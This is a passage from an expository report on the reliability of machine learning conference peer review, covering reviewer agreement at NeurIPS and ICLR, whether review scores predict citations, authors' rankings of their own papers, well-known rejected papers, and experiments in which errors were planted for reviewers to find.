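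Research areas may also have different scoring habits. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 by topic and compared papers with nearly the same average score. Among papers scoring about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful. These are the extremes of 55 topics, with data pooled over six years. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics was 6.18 percentage points.

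Chance accounts for some of even that smaller gap. If two topics each had 100 papers at this score and the same 50% chance of acceptance, their acceptance rates would typically differ by nearly 5 points. Xu and colleagues also tested all the topics together and found that topic helped predict acceptance after controlling for score and year (p = 0.018, or 0.028 in a stricter version). The effect is probably real but small for most pairs of topics, and its cause is unclear. Area chairs may be correcting for harsh scoring in some fields, using information that the scores leave out, or applying different standards.

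The 2014 model would mostly miss a scoring habit shared by a whole field. It measures a reviewer's harshness relative to their co-reviewers, so no one stands out if everyone in an area scores harshly. The model instead produces a lower estimate of the reviewers' shared view of the area's papers.

### Authors disagree about their own papers

A rejected author may suspect that the reviewers didn't read the paper properly. Co-authors know their papers far better than any reviewer does, so comparing their judgments is a way to test how much disagreement would remain if everyone had read carefully. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed NeurIPS authors just after the 2021 submission deadline. They asked authors to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance and, if they had several submissions, to rank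 them by scientific contribution.

When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed on about a third of pairs, compared with the half expected from random rankings. If opinions follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two co-authors' views, higher than the roughly 0.3 between two reviewers. Co-authors may have their own reasons to differ, such as preferring the paper they led, but the result still suggests that even careful readers would often disagree about what a paper contributes.

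When a committee accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author ranked the rejected paper higher about a third of the time. This does not show who was right, and co-authors disagreed with each other about as often as authors disagreed with committees.

Authors were much worse at predicting their chances. Although the survey included NeurIPS's acceptance rate over the previous four years, about 21%, their median prediction was 70%, and more than 5% of predictions were 100%. The actual rate that year was 25.8%. Predictions up to 35% were fairly accurate, but higher ones had no relationship with the outcome, so papers given a 90% chance were no more likely to be accepted than those given 50%.

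Rastogi and colleagues received predictions for 26.7% of author-paper pairs. People with strong papers do not seem to have been especially likely to respond, since 27% of the predictions were for papers that NeurIPS later accepted, close to the overall acceptance rate. Overconfidence on this scale helps explain why review feels more arbitrary than it is. If most authors expect acceptance and three quarters of papers are rejected, many authors will blame bad luck or bad reviewers even when the committee was consistent.

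### Two analyses of ICLR

The NeurIPS experiments found no clear change between 2014 and 2021, but results from only two years cannot show much of a trend. Two analyses from 2026 use the scores that ICLR publishes every year to estimate how much reviewers agree, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions.

Huang studied 134,912 reviews from 2017 to 2025 and estimated how much of the variation in scores was shared by a paper's reviewers. The share was 58% in 2017 and between 38% and 48% in every later year, with no statistically significant trend. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper, using the usual number of reviewers for that year. Disagreement between the simulated committees rose by 0.25 percentage points a year, which was not statistically significant either.

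Arbuzov and colleagues used first-round ratings to estimate the correlation between two reviews of the same paper in each year from 2023 to 2027. The table shows that it fell every year. The last column extends their simulation of ICLR 2027 to the earlier years and gives the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% by the reviewers' shared view.

| ICLR | Papers with ratings | Correlation, first round | Correlation, final ratings | Simulated: accepted papers that belong |
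|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 67.5% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 65.7% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 64.8% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | not available | 63.9% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | not available | 58.5% |

Most of the apparent conflict between the two analyses comes from using scores from different stages of review. Huang used final scores, given after rebuttal and discussion. For final scores from 2023 to 2025, the two analyses agree to within 0.01, and neither shows a trend. Only the first-round ratings show a decline.

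Disagreement in final scores can stay level while disagreement in initial scores grows, because reviewers change their scores in between and these changes bring a paper's scores closer together. Among papers that reached a decision, reviewers raised 17% of ratings in 2023 and 30% in 2025, so these changes may have hidden the growth in initial disagreement.

Withdrawn papers explain another part of the rise in disagreement. When Huang kept every simulated committee at two reviewers, disagreement rose by 0.62 points a year, a statistically significant increase. But that simulation covered only papers that reached a decision. Withdrawn papers are mostly weak ones that any committee would reject, and their share in the records grew from zero in 2017 to 25% in 2025. Their withdrawal left a larger share of borderline papers, so disagreement would have risen even if reviewers had behaved as before.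 Including withdrawn papers cut the increase to 0.21 points a year, which could be due to chance.

Leaving out withdrawn papers also lowers the correlation between reviewers, because reviewers agree most easily on those papers. For 2025, it lowers the first-round correlation from 0.22 to 0.16. Huang simulated reviewers who were equally reliable every year and found that their estimated reliability declined as more low-scoring papers were removed. But Arbuzov and colleagues included withdrawn papers in their yearly estimates wherever the records allowed, so withdrawals cannot explain the first-round decline they found. The 2027 data lack most withdrawn papers, but adding 190 that had ratings barely changed the result.

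Both analyses have weaknesses. Huang had only nine yearly figures, enough to reliably detect an increase of about 0.6 or 0.7 points a year but not a smaller one. Arbuzov and colleagues had data from slightly different moments in each year's schedule, which could distort comparisons between years because agreement rises quickly once discussion begins. Their margins of error overlap for most neighbouring years, though the five-year decline is much too large to be sampling error. The evidence suggests that first-round ratings really have become worse at separating papers, but it does not show that final decisions have become less consistent.

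### Papers moved closer together

The correlation between reviewers can fall because they disagree more about each paper or because the papers differ less from one another. ICLR kept the same rating scale from 2023 to 2025, which allowed Arbuzov and colleagues to check both explanations. The variance among reviews of the same paper fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, while the variance between papers fell by a third, from 0.73 to 0.49. As a result, an ordinary difference of opinion now changes a paper's rank more than it used to.

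The change came at the top of the scale, where ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total. The share of low ratings hardly moved. By 2025, about 60% of ratings were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the acceptance threshold. The new submissions may include more middling papers, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give high ratings, but it is not possible to tell which from the scores.

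*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) also counts against the popular explanation that reviewers have become careless. It examines the text of reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for language research, and measures how much substance a review contained, whether authors could act on it, and whether it tied its criticisms to specific parts of the paper. The median review showed no consistent decline on these measures. The worst reviews could still have become worse, and a detailed review can be wrong, but these results show little sign of a general collapse in effort.

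ICLR's rules may have harmed its acceptance decisions in 2027 more than disagreement between reviewers did. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance fell by 5.4 percentage points that year, and lower agreement between reviewers accounted for only 0.7 points of the drop. The other 4.7 points came from having about three reviews per paper instead of four and a rating scale with four levels instead of six.

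### Adding reviewers

More reviews make an average score more reliable, but each additional review helps less than the last. If individual opinion has v times the variance of the shared view, the average scores of two committees with k reviewers each will have a correlation of k/(k + v). The table applies this formula to the values of v for NeurIPS 2014 (2.45) and ICLR 2027 (4.21).

| Reviewers per committee | Correlation, NeurIPS 2014 | Correlation, ICLR 2027 |
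|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Adding reviewers has a smaller effect on decisions. In Huang's simulation of ICLR 2025, two committees disagreed on 30.3% of papers with two reviewers each, 26.7% with three and 24.2% with four. Arbuzov and colleagues estimated that giving every 2027 paper as many reviews as papers received in 2026 would take about 33,000 more reviews, or 50 working years, and would raise the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%.

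Increasing the number of reviews per paper from three to eight would help good papers considerably. In the simulation of NeurIPS by Arbuzov and colleagues, this raised the chance of acceptance from 74% to 90% for papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. At two hours per review, eight reviews for each of the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 would take about 246 working years, compared with 92 for three. The extra reviews would average out individual opinions but not any prejudice that reviewers share.

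Conferences could instead review some papers more thoroughly than others. Arbuzov and colleagues propose that submitting authors rank short summaries of one another's papers, and that only the top-ranked papers get full reviews. In their simulation, this took a little over half the time of the present system and accepted 95.5% of the papers in that same group. The result depends on the untested assumption that ranking a summary is about as reliable as reviewing the whole paper.

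### Finer rating scales

A scale with few levels produces ties. With three reviews on ICLR's four-level scale, 21% of the papers in the simulated 2027 conference had an average rating exactly at the cutoff, for example from two 2s and a 3. The simulation picked among them at random. Real area chairs can read the reviews, but the scores don't help them choose among those papers.

Huang tested the effect of a coarser scale by converting ICLR's 2021 scores from a ten-point scale to a four-level one. The estimated share of variation that reviewers had in common fell from 0.376 to 0.345. That difference could be chance, but the estimate also became about two fifths less precise. In 2020, when ICLR used a four-level scale, nearly a quarter of papers got identical scores from all their reviewers.

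According to the 2027 simulation, returning to six levels would recover about two percentage points in the share of accepted papers that deserve acceptance, without adding reviewing time. Using more than six levels would help little, because a finer scale records reviewers' opinions more precisely but does not make them agree. Even a continuous scale would have raised the 2026 share by only 1.3 points over the six levels ICLR used that year.

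### Why discussion doesn't bring committees together

Discussion can make scores within a committee look much more reliable without bringing separate committees much closer to agreement. Among ICLR 2025 papers that were not withdrawn, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 in the first round to 0.33 at the end. When NeurIPS compared separate committees in 2021, discussion barely changed the correlation between their average scores.

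Discussion can bring the reviewers on each committee into agreement without bringing the two committees any closer together. Suppose one committee gives a paper 4, 6 and 8, and another gives it 3, 4 and 5. If each settles on its own average after discussion, the scores become 6, 6, 6 and 4, 4, 4, and the averages are still two points apart. In the 2021 experiment, the two committees reached opposite unanimous decisions on 24 duplicated papers.

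At ICLR in 2025, reviewers were much more likely to raise an unusually low score than to lower an unusually high one. They raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other reviews, but lowered only 5% of those at least 2.5 points above them. Many papers had a single low review, at least two points below all the rest. When that reviewer raised the score, ICLR accepted the paper 53% of the time, compared with 19% when they did not. The records don't show whether the higher score led to the acceptance or came after the committee had already decided.

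Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the effect of such changes when reviewers learn nothing new. They adjusted each first-round rating by a change drawn from real reviews that had started with a similar rating and a similar distance from the other reviewers. In the 2025 version, the correlation between reviews rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the share of selected papers that deserved selection fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. So higher agreement alone is no evidence that discussion improved the decisions. The simulation cannot show that real discussions make decisions worse, because it leaves out what reviewers learn from rebuttals.

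The comparison between conferences is also imperfect because the ICLR figures measure agreement within committees, while the NeurIPS figures measure agreement between them. Uneven rebuttals may also have made the NeurIPS committees disagree more. But studies of grant applications show a similar pattern. Arbuzov and colleagues cite one in which members of a panel agreed more after discussion while separate panels agreed less with each other, and another in which two panels agreed equally well with or without discussion.

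### The case for some disagreement

Lawrence prefers inconsistent errors to consistent ones, and a hypothetical example illustrates the case for this. Suppose most reviewers dislike some work that is sound but unfashionable. If each committee has a 60% chance of rejecting it and decides independently, a paper submitted up to three times has a 78% chance of being accepted. Differences in taste among reviewers can therefore help a field accept work that most of them undervalue.

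The same arithmetic applies to bad papers. If each committee has an 80% chance of noticing a serious error, a paper that keeps the error still has a 49% chance of getting through in three attempts. The argument therefore supports variety much more in judging importance than in checking proofs or experiments, where a reviewer who misses an error adds nothing useful.

Inconsistency also harms some researchers more than others. Luck partly averages out for someone with thirty submissions, but a doctoral student may have only two before applying for a job. Cortes and Lawrence therefore recommend caution when judging individual researchers by how many papers they have at top conferences, especially early in their careers or over the short periods that companies use for performance reviews.

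## Whether review scores predict a paper's influence

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence went back to the papers submitted to NeurIPS 2014 to see whether the ones reviewers had scored highest had become the most influential. They measured influence by citations, the number of later papers that refer to a given paper. Most papers collect a few citations and a handful collect thousands, so Cortes and Lawrence used a logarithm to keep that handful from dominating the result:

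citation impact = log₁₀(1 + citations)

On this scale, a paper with 9 citations gets 1, one with 99 gets 2 and one with 999 gets 3.

### Seven years after NeurIPS 2014

Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between average review score and citation impact was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so it could easily be zero. If both quantities follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.051 means the higher-scored of two accepted papers gets more citations about 52% of the time.

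Answers to two other questions on the review form correlated more strongly with citation impact. The correlation was 0.16 for the yes-or-no mark for possible major impact. It was highest, at 0.25, for reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, although that rating isn't meant to judge the paper. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear writing both makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations. Reviewers may also be more confident about popular topics, where more people can cite the work. Even a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in citation impact.

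Rejected papers are harder to track because authors retitle them and send them elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence searched the academic search engine Semantic Scholar for papers with a similar title and the same contact author, and found 680 of the 1,264 that NeurIPS had rejected. For these, the correlation between score and citation impact was 0.22, with a standard error of 0.038, which is still weak but clearly above zero. The higher-scored of two such papers would have more citations about 57% of the time.

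Other venues had published 427 of the 680 rejected papers, 177 were only on arXiv, and 76 were PDFs elsewhere online. The most common destinations were AAAI, a general AI conference (72 papers), AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics (57), and ICML (33), while 15 papers got into NeurIPS in a later year. Convenience probably played a part, since AAAI's deadline fell six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions and AISTATS's fell about a month after. Some of the rejected papers later received hundreds or thousands of citations, and the most cited one had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

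Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. "Good" seems generous for a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers, though the true figure may be higher. Authors had probably abandoned many of the 584 papers that the search missed, and if those had mostly scored low, reviewers were better at spotting weak work than the traced papers suggest. The conclusion that reviewers were bad at identifying good papers rests on the correlation being much lower among accepted papers, at 0.051, and that comparison is unfair to the reviewers.

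### The narrow range of accepted scores

Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, so their scores vary little, while the other factors that affect citations vary as much as they do across all submissions. The correlation between scores and citations would therefore be lower among accepted papers even if reviewers judged strong papers as well as weak ones.

A rough calculation shows how much lower. Suppose the scores of all submissions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the conference accepts the top quarter. The standard deviation is then 0.73 among rejected papers and 0.49 among accepted ones. Suppose also that an extra point of score adds the same amount to citation impact in both groups, and that papers scatter equally widely around that trend. For a correlation r, the quantity r/√(1 − r²) is then proportional to the spread of the scores. Among rejected papers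 it is

0.22 / √(1 − 0.22²) = 0.226

and among accepted papers it should be

0.226 × 0.49 / 0.73 = 0.152

Turning this back into a correlation gives 0.152/√(1 + 0.152²), or 0.15.

So the narrow range explains about two fifths of the gap between 0.22 and 0.051. Chance could explain the rest. Allowing for the uncertainty in both measured figures, 0.051 is about 1.8 standard errors below 0.15, which suggests a real difference but falls short of the usual threshold of two.

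This calculation is illustrative, and its assumptions are only roughly true. NeurIPS didn't accept papers strictly by score, so the accepted papers' scores were more spread out than the calculation assumes, and the narrower range of scores explains less of the gap. The same is true if the untraced papers mostly had low scores. But departing from the scores can also lower the correlation among accepted papers, because chairs usually have a reason for accepting a low-scoring paper, and such papers may be better than their scores suggest.

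The same assumptions imply a correlation of about 0.29 between review scores and citations across all submissions, before counting any boost that acceptance itself gives to citations. This is low partly because the scores are noisy. Correcting for this noise, using the 0.55 correlation between the two committees' average scores, raises the correlation to about 0.40. Even a paper's average score from very many reviewers would then leave more than four fifths of the variation in citations unexplained.

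### Later conferences

Later studies have repeated the comparison with ICLR and NeurIPS papers. The studies measure citations somewhat differently, so small differences between rows of this table mean little.

| Conference | Papers compared | Correlation of score with citations |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2014 | 680 rejected and traced | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 | all submissions | 0.46 |
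| ICLR 2020 | accepted as posters | 0.17 |
| ICLR 2020 | rejected or retracted | 0.22 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 2,285 accepted | 0.085 |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 2,553 accepted | 0.085 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 2,963 accepted | 0.103 |
| ICLR 2025, even sample of scores | all 232 | 0.57 |
| ICLR 2025, even sample of scores | accepted | 0.43 |
| ICLR 2025, even sample of scores | rejected | 0.41 |

The ICLR 2020 figures come from Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*. They ranked papers by citations per day online and compared this ranking with the ranking by review score. The correlation is 0.46 overall but less than half that within each group. Tran and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to exposure, because high-scoring papers get into the conference and people then cite them because they saw them there.

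The narrow range must also account for some of that drop. By the calculation above, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.29 for the whole pool, so exposure, or something else that sets accepted papers apart, has to explain only the rise from 0.29 to 0.46. The same calculation gives about 0.15 among accepted papers, close to the 0.17 that Tran and colleagues found for posters. Reviewers at ICLR 2020 therefore seem to have been about equally poor at judging strong and weak papers. However, most of these papers had been public for only about a year, and early citations may not reflect lasting influence.

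Among ICLR's 107 spotlights and 48 orals, the correlation between review scores and influence was essentially zero. These groups are too small, and their scores too similar, for this to be strong evidence.

*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports the NeurIPS figures for 2021 to 2023. They cover 7,801 accepted papers, enough to show that the correlation is small but real. The 2014 result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.09, so that year's "no correlation" was probably a weak one that 414 papers were too few to detect. The later figures exclude papers with no citations, which may lower the correlations a little.

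The ICLR 2025 figures are much higher because of how Huang and Zhou chose papers for *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026). They were testing AI reviewers and wanted examples of every score, so they took 30 papers at each level from 2 to 8 and every available paper at 1, 9 and 10. Their estimates of reviewer noise suggest that average scores were spread almost twice as widely in this sample as among all the papers ICLR reviewed that year. Adjusting for the wider spread lowers 0.57 to roughly 0.35, not far from the 0.29 estimated for 2014.

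Reviewers can evidently tell a paper that deserves a 9 from one that deserves a 6, and the better papers are later cited more. But most of a conference's difficult decisions are between papers that average a 5 and papers that average a 6, and in that range, scores are a very weak predictor of future influence.

Comparing papers that were barely accepted with papers that were barely rejected would help show how much of accepted papers' citation advantage comes from acceptance itself, because the two groups should be similar in quality and differ mainly in the conference's decision. There doesn't seem to be a proper study of this kind for these conferences, so the size of that effect is unknown.

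Averaging review scores also hides disagreement between reviewers. A paper that gets a 9 and a 3 has the same average as one that gets two 6s, but it may be bolder. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that highly cited ICLR papers tended to have more divided reviews. This finding is consistent with the view that some disagreement is worth keeping, although a wide spread of scores alone is hardly a reason to accept a paper.

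### What citations measure

All of these results use citations as the standard, but citations are a flawed measure of influence and a worse one of quality. Cortes and Lawrence point out that citation counts leave out adoption by industry, use in public policy and public awareness. A paper that is wrong can still be widely cited, because other researchers may build on it before anyone notices the error, or cite it to criticise it. If a committee rejected such a paper because of a broken proof, the rejection would look like a mistake in a citation study.

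Several influences raise a paper's citations without making it any better, and some also raise its chance of acceptance. Tran and colleagues found that area chairs at ICLR 2020 were more likely to accept a paper with a much-cited senior author than another paper with the same scores. Well-known authors also tend to attract readers wherever they publish, so fame can make accepted papers look like better choices than they were. Early posting gives a paper more time to collect citations, which is why Tran and colleagues counted citations per day. The way attention is spread among preprints also affects citations.

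Papers in popular fields also get more citations. A solid paper on language models has thousands of researchers who might cite it, while an excellent one on a small branch of statistics may have fifty. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics* suggests that this may weaken the correlation between review scores and citations at broad conferences such as NeurIPS and ICLR. If reviewers compare each paper with others in its field, they can judge quality accurately and still predict citations badly.

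The main score that NeurIPS reviewers gave in 2014 combined several criteria, and the review form asked about impact separately. The form's instructions gave the example of a technically strong paper that was unlikely to lead to much further research. Reviewers weren't asked to predict citations, so a weak correlation between scores and citations isn't proof that they did their job badly. But it does undermine the common habit of treating a high score or an oral presentation as a prediction that a paper will be influential.

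### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, tested whether authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations. Authors greatly overestimate their papers' chances of acceptance, but an author who overrates every paper can still rank them sensibly.

Just after the ICML 2023 deadline, researchers asked authors with several submissions to rank their papers by quality and significance. They received rankings from 1,342 authors, covering 2,592 papers. They reliably matched 1,527 of those papers to citation records and counted their citations over 16 months from July 2023. Half had fewer than five citations, and one had 979.

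The papers that authors ranked first among their own averaged 20 citations, twice as many as those they ranked last. The comparison is between papers by the same author, so fame and field cannot explain much of the difference. Posting dates differed by only four days on average, and Su and colleagues got similar results when they excluded self-citations.

They then repeated the comparison using review scores, setting each author's highest-scored paper against the lowest-scored one.

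| Average citations | Accepted: top | Accepted: bottom | Rejected: top | Rejected: bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Sorted by score after rebuttal | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do. For accepted papers, much of that advantage comes from one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below their other submissions. If each group contains one paper for each of the 280 authors, leaving that paper out would cut the gap in average citations between the top and bottom groups from 13.5 to about 10 for authors' rankings, and raise it from 7.9 to about 11 for review scores. The upper quartiles are the same under both methods, at 21 citations for the top group and 15 for the bottom group.

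The evidence favoring authors' rankings over review scores is stronger among rejected papers, where the rankings separated papers by influence well and the scores barely did. This makes some sense, because reviewers have little reason to distinguish carefully between two papers they want to reject.

Authors may also have helped their predictions come true, since they are likely to give more talks about a paper they believe in, tidy up its code and promote it online. Su and colleagues argue that publicity at the conference came too late to affect the earliest citations, but this doesn't rule out earlier promotion. More than a quarter of the submissions were on arXiv before the deadline, so some authors already knew, when they filled in the survey, how readers had reacted.

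ICML found the results convincing enough to use rankings, cautiously, at its 2026 conference. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, Su and Su describe a procedure that changes the scores as little as possible to make them fit the author's order. Suppose four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, and the author ranks the paper that scored 4 above the one that scored 7. The procedure gives both of those papers 5.5 and leaves the other two alone. A large change shows that the author and the reviewers disagree, so the area chair can reread the reviews or call in another reviewer.

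The area chair learns the rough size of the change but not its direction, so the system flags a paper without recommending acceptance. This seems about right for evidence of this strength. Su and Su also cite proofs that, under certain conditions, authors do best by ranking their submissions honestly. Authors with only one submission don't benefit from the system because they have nothing to rank.

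### Famous rejections

People who distrust peer review often point to important papers that conferences turned down. The evidence for these stories varies.

The best-documented case of an influential paper being rejected is that of word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar lists. Its lead author, Tomas Mikolov, said when he received an award at NeurIPS in 2023 that ICLR had rejected the original paper ten years earlier, according to CIIRC, the Czech institute where he worked. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), the original paper, is still listed in bibliographic records as a poster at the 2013 ICLR workshop. The award went to a follow-up paper that NeurIPS had accepted in 2013 and that had over 40,000 citations.

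*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. A conference rejected the paper, and Vinyals, discouraged, moved on to other topics, according to *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*, a Quanta Magazine article for which he was interviewed. Google lists the paper as a NeurIPS workshop paper, and it never had a full conference publication. It has more than 25,000 citations, and companies now routinely use distillation to make AI cheaper to run.

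Blockchain News' *AI Model Distillation* reports that, according to Jeff Dean, the third author, NeurIPS 2014 rejected the distillation paper because it was "unlikely to have significant impact". This account is secondhand, but the wording is close to an option on that year's review form, "unlikely to have much impact". Cortes and Lawrence do not name the rejected paper that was cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. If Dean's account is right, the distillation paper is an obvious candidate.

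A less certain case comes from a forum post, Joanne's *Rejection ≠ Failure*, which relays Saining Xie's recollection that NeurIPS rejected *Deeply-Supervised Nets* despite scores of 8, 8 and 7. The paper appeared at AISTATS in 2015 and won that conference's award for lasting influence ten years later. On the scale NeurIPS used in 2014, an 8 meant a clear accept, so if the scores are right, the reviewers recognised a good paper that was then rejected later in the process.

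On the same forum, a user called river discusses ICLR 2024's rejection of Mamba, a design for handling long sequences efficiently. People often cite RoBERTa, an improved way of training the language model BERT, as another example. The anonymous *RoBERTa* manuscript shows that it was submitted to ICLR 2020, but not what the committee decided. It describes the work as "a replication study of BERT pretraining", and a committee that values originality could reasonably reject such a paper even if it expected thousands of people to use the result.

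These cases show that committees wrongly reject some papers, judged by later influence, including some very influential ones. They can't show how often this happens. People remember the rejected papers that became famous, forget those that deserved rejection, and rarely mention influential papers that were accepted at the first attempt. Authors may also have improved a paper after its rejection, in which case the committee never saw the version that people admire.

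Measuring how often peer review rejects papers that become influential requires a complete group of papers, chosen before anyone knows which will succeed. The ICML 2023 data come closest to such a group. ICML rejected 7 (32%) of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 53%, and the data include only papers that their authors had ranked.

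Weakly predictive scores would produce a share of about that size. Suppose a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, and that scores and citation impact follow bell curves. If the two correlate at 0.29, the conference will reject about 45% of the papers that end up in the top 1% by citations. At 0.46, it will reject about 27%. A top-1% paper would still be two or three times as likely to be accepted as an average submission. With tens of thousands of submissions a year, a conference could therefore select much better than chance and still reject several dozen of these highly cited papers.

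## How many errors reviewers find

Unlike a paper's future influence, an error such as a broken proof can be detected at review time. Researchers can therefore test reviewers by planting an error in a paper, sending it out for review and counting how many reviewers point it out.

### One paper, three planted errors

Nihar Shah and colleagues ran such a test at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024, with the cooperation of its program chairs and the approval of an ethics board. Shah describes the design in the tutorial slides of Khuong and colleagues. The researchers created a paper and three variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. They put the errors in the main text so that no reviewer could miss one by skipping an appendix. The conference's review process produced 79 reviews.

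Shah presented the results in a talk at Johns Hopkins University, which the student newspaper covered in Makkuni (2025), *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*. One error was blatant, one less apparent and one extremely subtle. By the newspaper's count, 54 reviewers did not comment on the part of the paper with the error, 19 thought that part was sound, and one questioned it.

The newspaper reports these counts for the blatant error alone. That is hard to believe, because 74 of the 79 reviews would then have gone to just one of the three variants. The counts more likely cover all three variants and leave out five reviewers. Shah's slides also mention one reviewer who "said both", which presumably means the reviewer praised the faulty part and also questioned it. If the five missing reviewers questioned the error too, the total would be at most 7 of 79. On this reading, between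 1% and 9% of reviewers noticed that something was wrong.

Even if each reviewer had a 9% chance of questioning the error, the chance that at least one of three independent reviewers would question it is only 24%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 4%.

Shah calls generalizability an important limitation. All three variants came from a single paper, and reviewers might do better with another topic or a clearer text. Reviewers who didn't mention the error may also have doubted the faulty step, since someone who has already decided to reject a paper as unoriginal may not bother to write about it. But that can't explain the 19 reviewers who judged the faulty part to be sound. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), which Shah co-wrote, cites his survey of peer review research for the broader finding that experts can miss major errors and still recommend acceptance.

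### Earlier tests in medicine

Medical journals have run larger tests of this kind, including three well-known ones. In 1998 *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent its reviewers a made-up manuscript about a trial in which propranolol, a heart drug, relieved migraine. The manuscript contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. Of 262 reviewers, 203 returned a review and 199 recommended a decision. Reviewers who found more errors gave harsher recommendations.

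| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

On average these reviewers found about a third of the major errors. Two thirds of the reviewers did not realise that the results failed to support the manuscript's conclusions.

In the same year, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted. The 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped them find more.

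Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) then tested whether training would help. They gave 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones, and trained some of the reviewers between the first paper and the second. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper, 2.7 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference. The error they noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection found it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

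These reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the major errors, a much higher rate than in Shah's test. The comparison is loose because the fields differ, the medical tests are old, and the errors were of a different kind. Medical reviewers learn to ask how a trial assigned its patients, a question that applies to every trial. In a machine learning paper, a reviewer may notice an error in the key contribution only by working through that paper's particular argument.

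A committee will find more errors than a single reviewer, but the gain is limited because some errors are hard for everyone to find. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of finding any given error, three reviewers would together find 64% of them. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 58% chance of finding any error in the easier half and no chance of finding the rest. Each reviewer would still find 29% on average, but three would together find only 46%, and even a hundred could not find more than 50%.

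Low detection rates did not always lead to bad recommendations. Only 15 of the 199 *Annals* reviewers (8%) wanted to accept the flawed manuscript as it was. A reviewer who has found two serious errors has enough to reject a paper and little reason to look for the other eight, so the medical tests make reviewers look worse than they are at keeping out bad papers. But the tests were also easier in one way, because ten major errors give a reviewer ten chances to become suspicious. Shah tested the harder case of a good paper with one wrong theorem.

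### Why reviewers rarely check

Reviewers usually don't try to verify a paper line by line. *The role of LLMs in academic reviewing*, published by ACM SIGOPS, a group for operating systems researchers, calls peer review "mostly a sanity check". Reviewers look for blatant errors and judge whether the claims are plausible, but they rarely have the capacity to check proofs or repeat experiments. The NeurIPS review form lets reviewers state that they did not check the mathematics carefully.

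Reviewers may also miss errors because they have to judge so many things at once. Xi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who evaluate several criteria at once can judge each of them less well. A NeurIPS reviewer rates a paper on four criteria and gives it an overall score, usually in a few hours. Checking a proof could take all of that time. The *BMJ* results fit this explanation, because neither training reviewers nor having them sign their reports gives them more time.

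### Fatal flaws at NeurIPS 2021

Studies that plant errors in papers measure how often reviewers miss errors the researchers already know about. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment gives some evidence about real errors, because when the two committees disagreed about a paper, the program chairs made the final decision and could still reject it for a "fatal flaw". In their email to authors, the chairs gave the example of "an error in a major result that cannot easily be fixed".

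*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chairs rejected four of the 203 papers on which the two committees split because of a fatal flaw. The other committee had chosen one of these for a spotlight talk and three for posters. The committees disagreed about whether two other papers had a fatal flaw. NeurIPS accepted those two on conditions that the committees set together, and both eventually got in.

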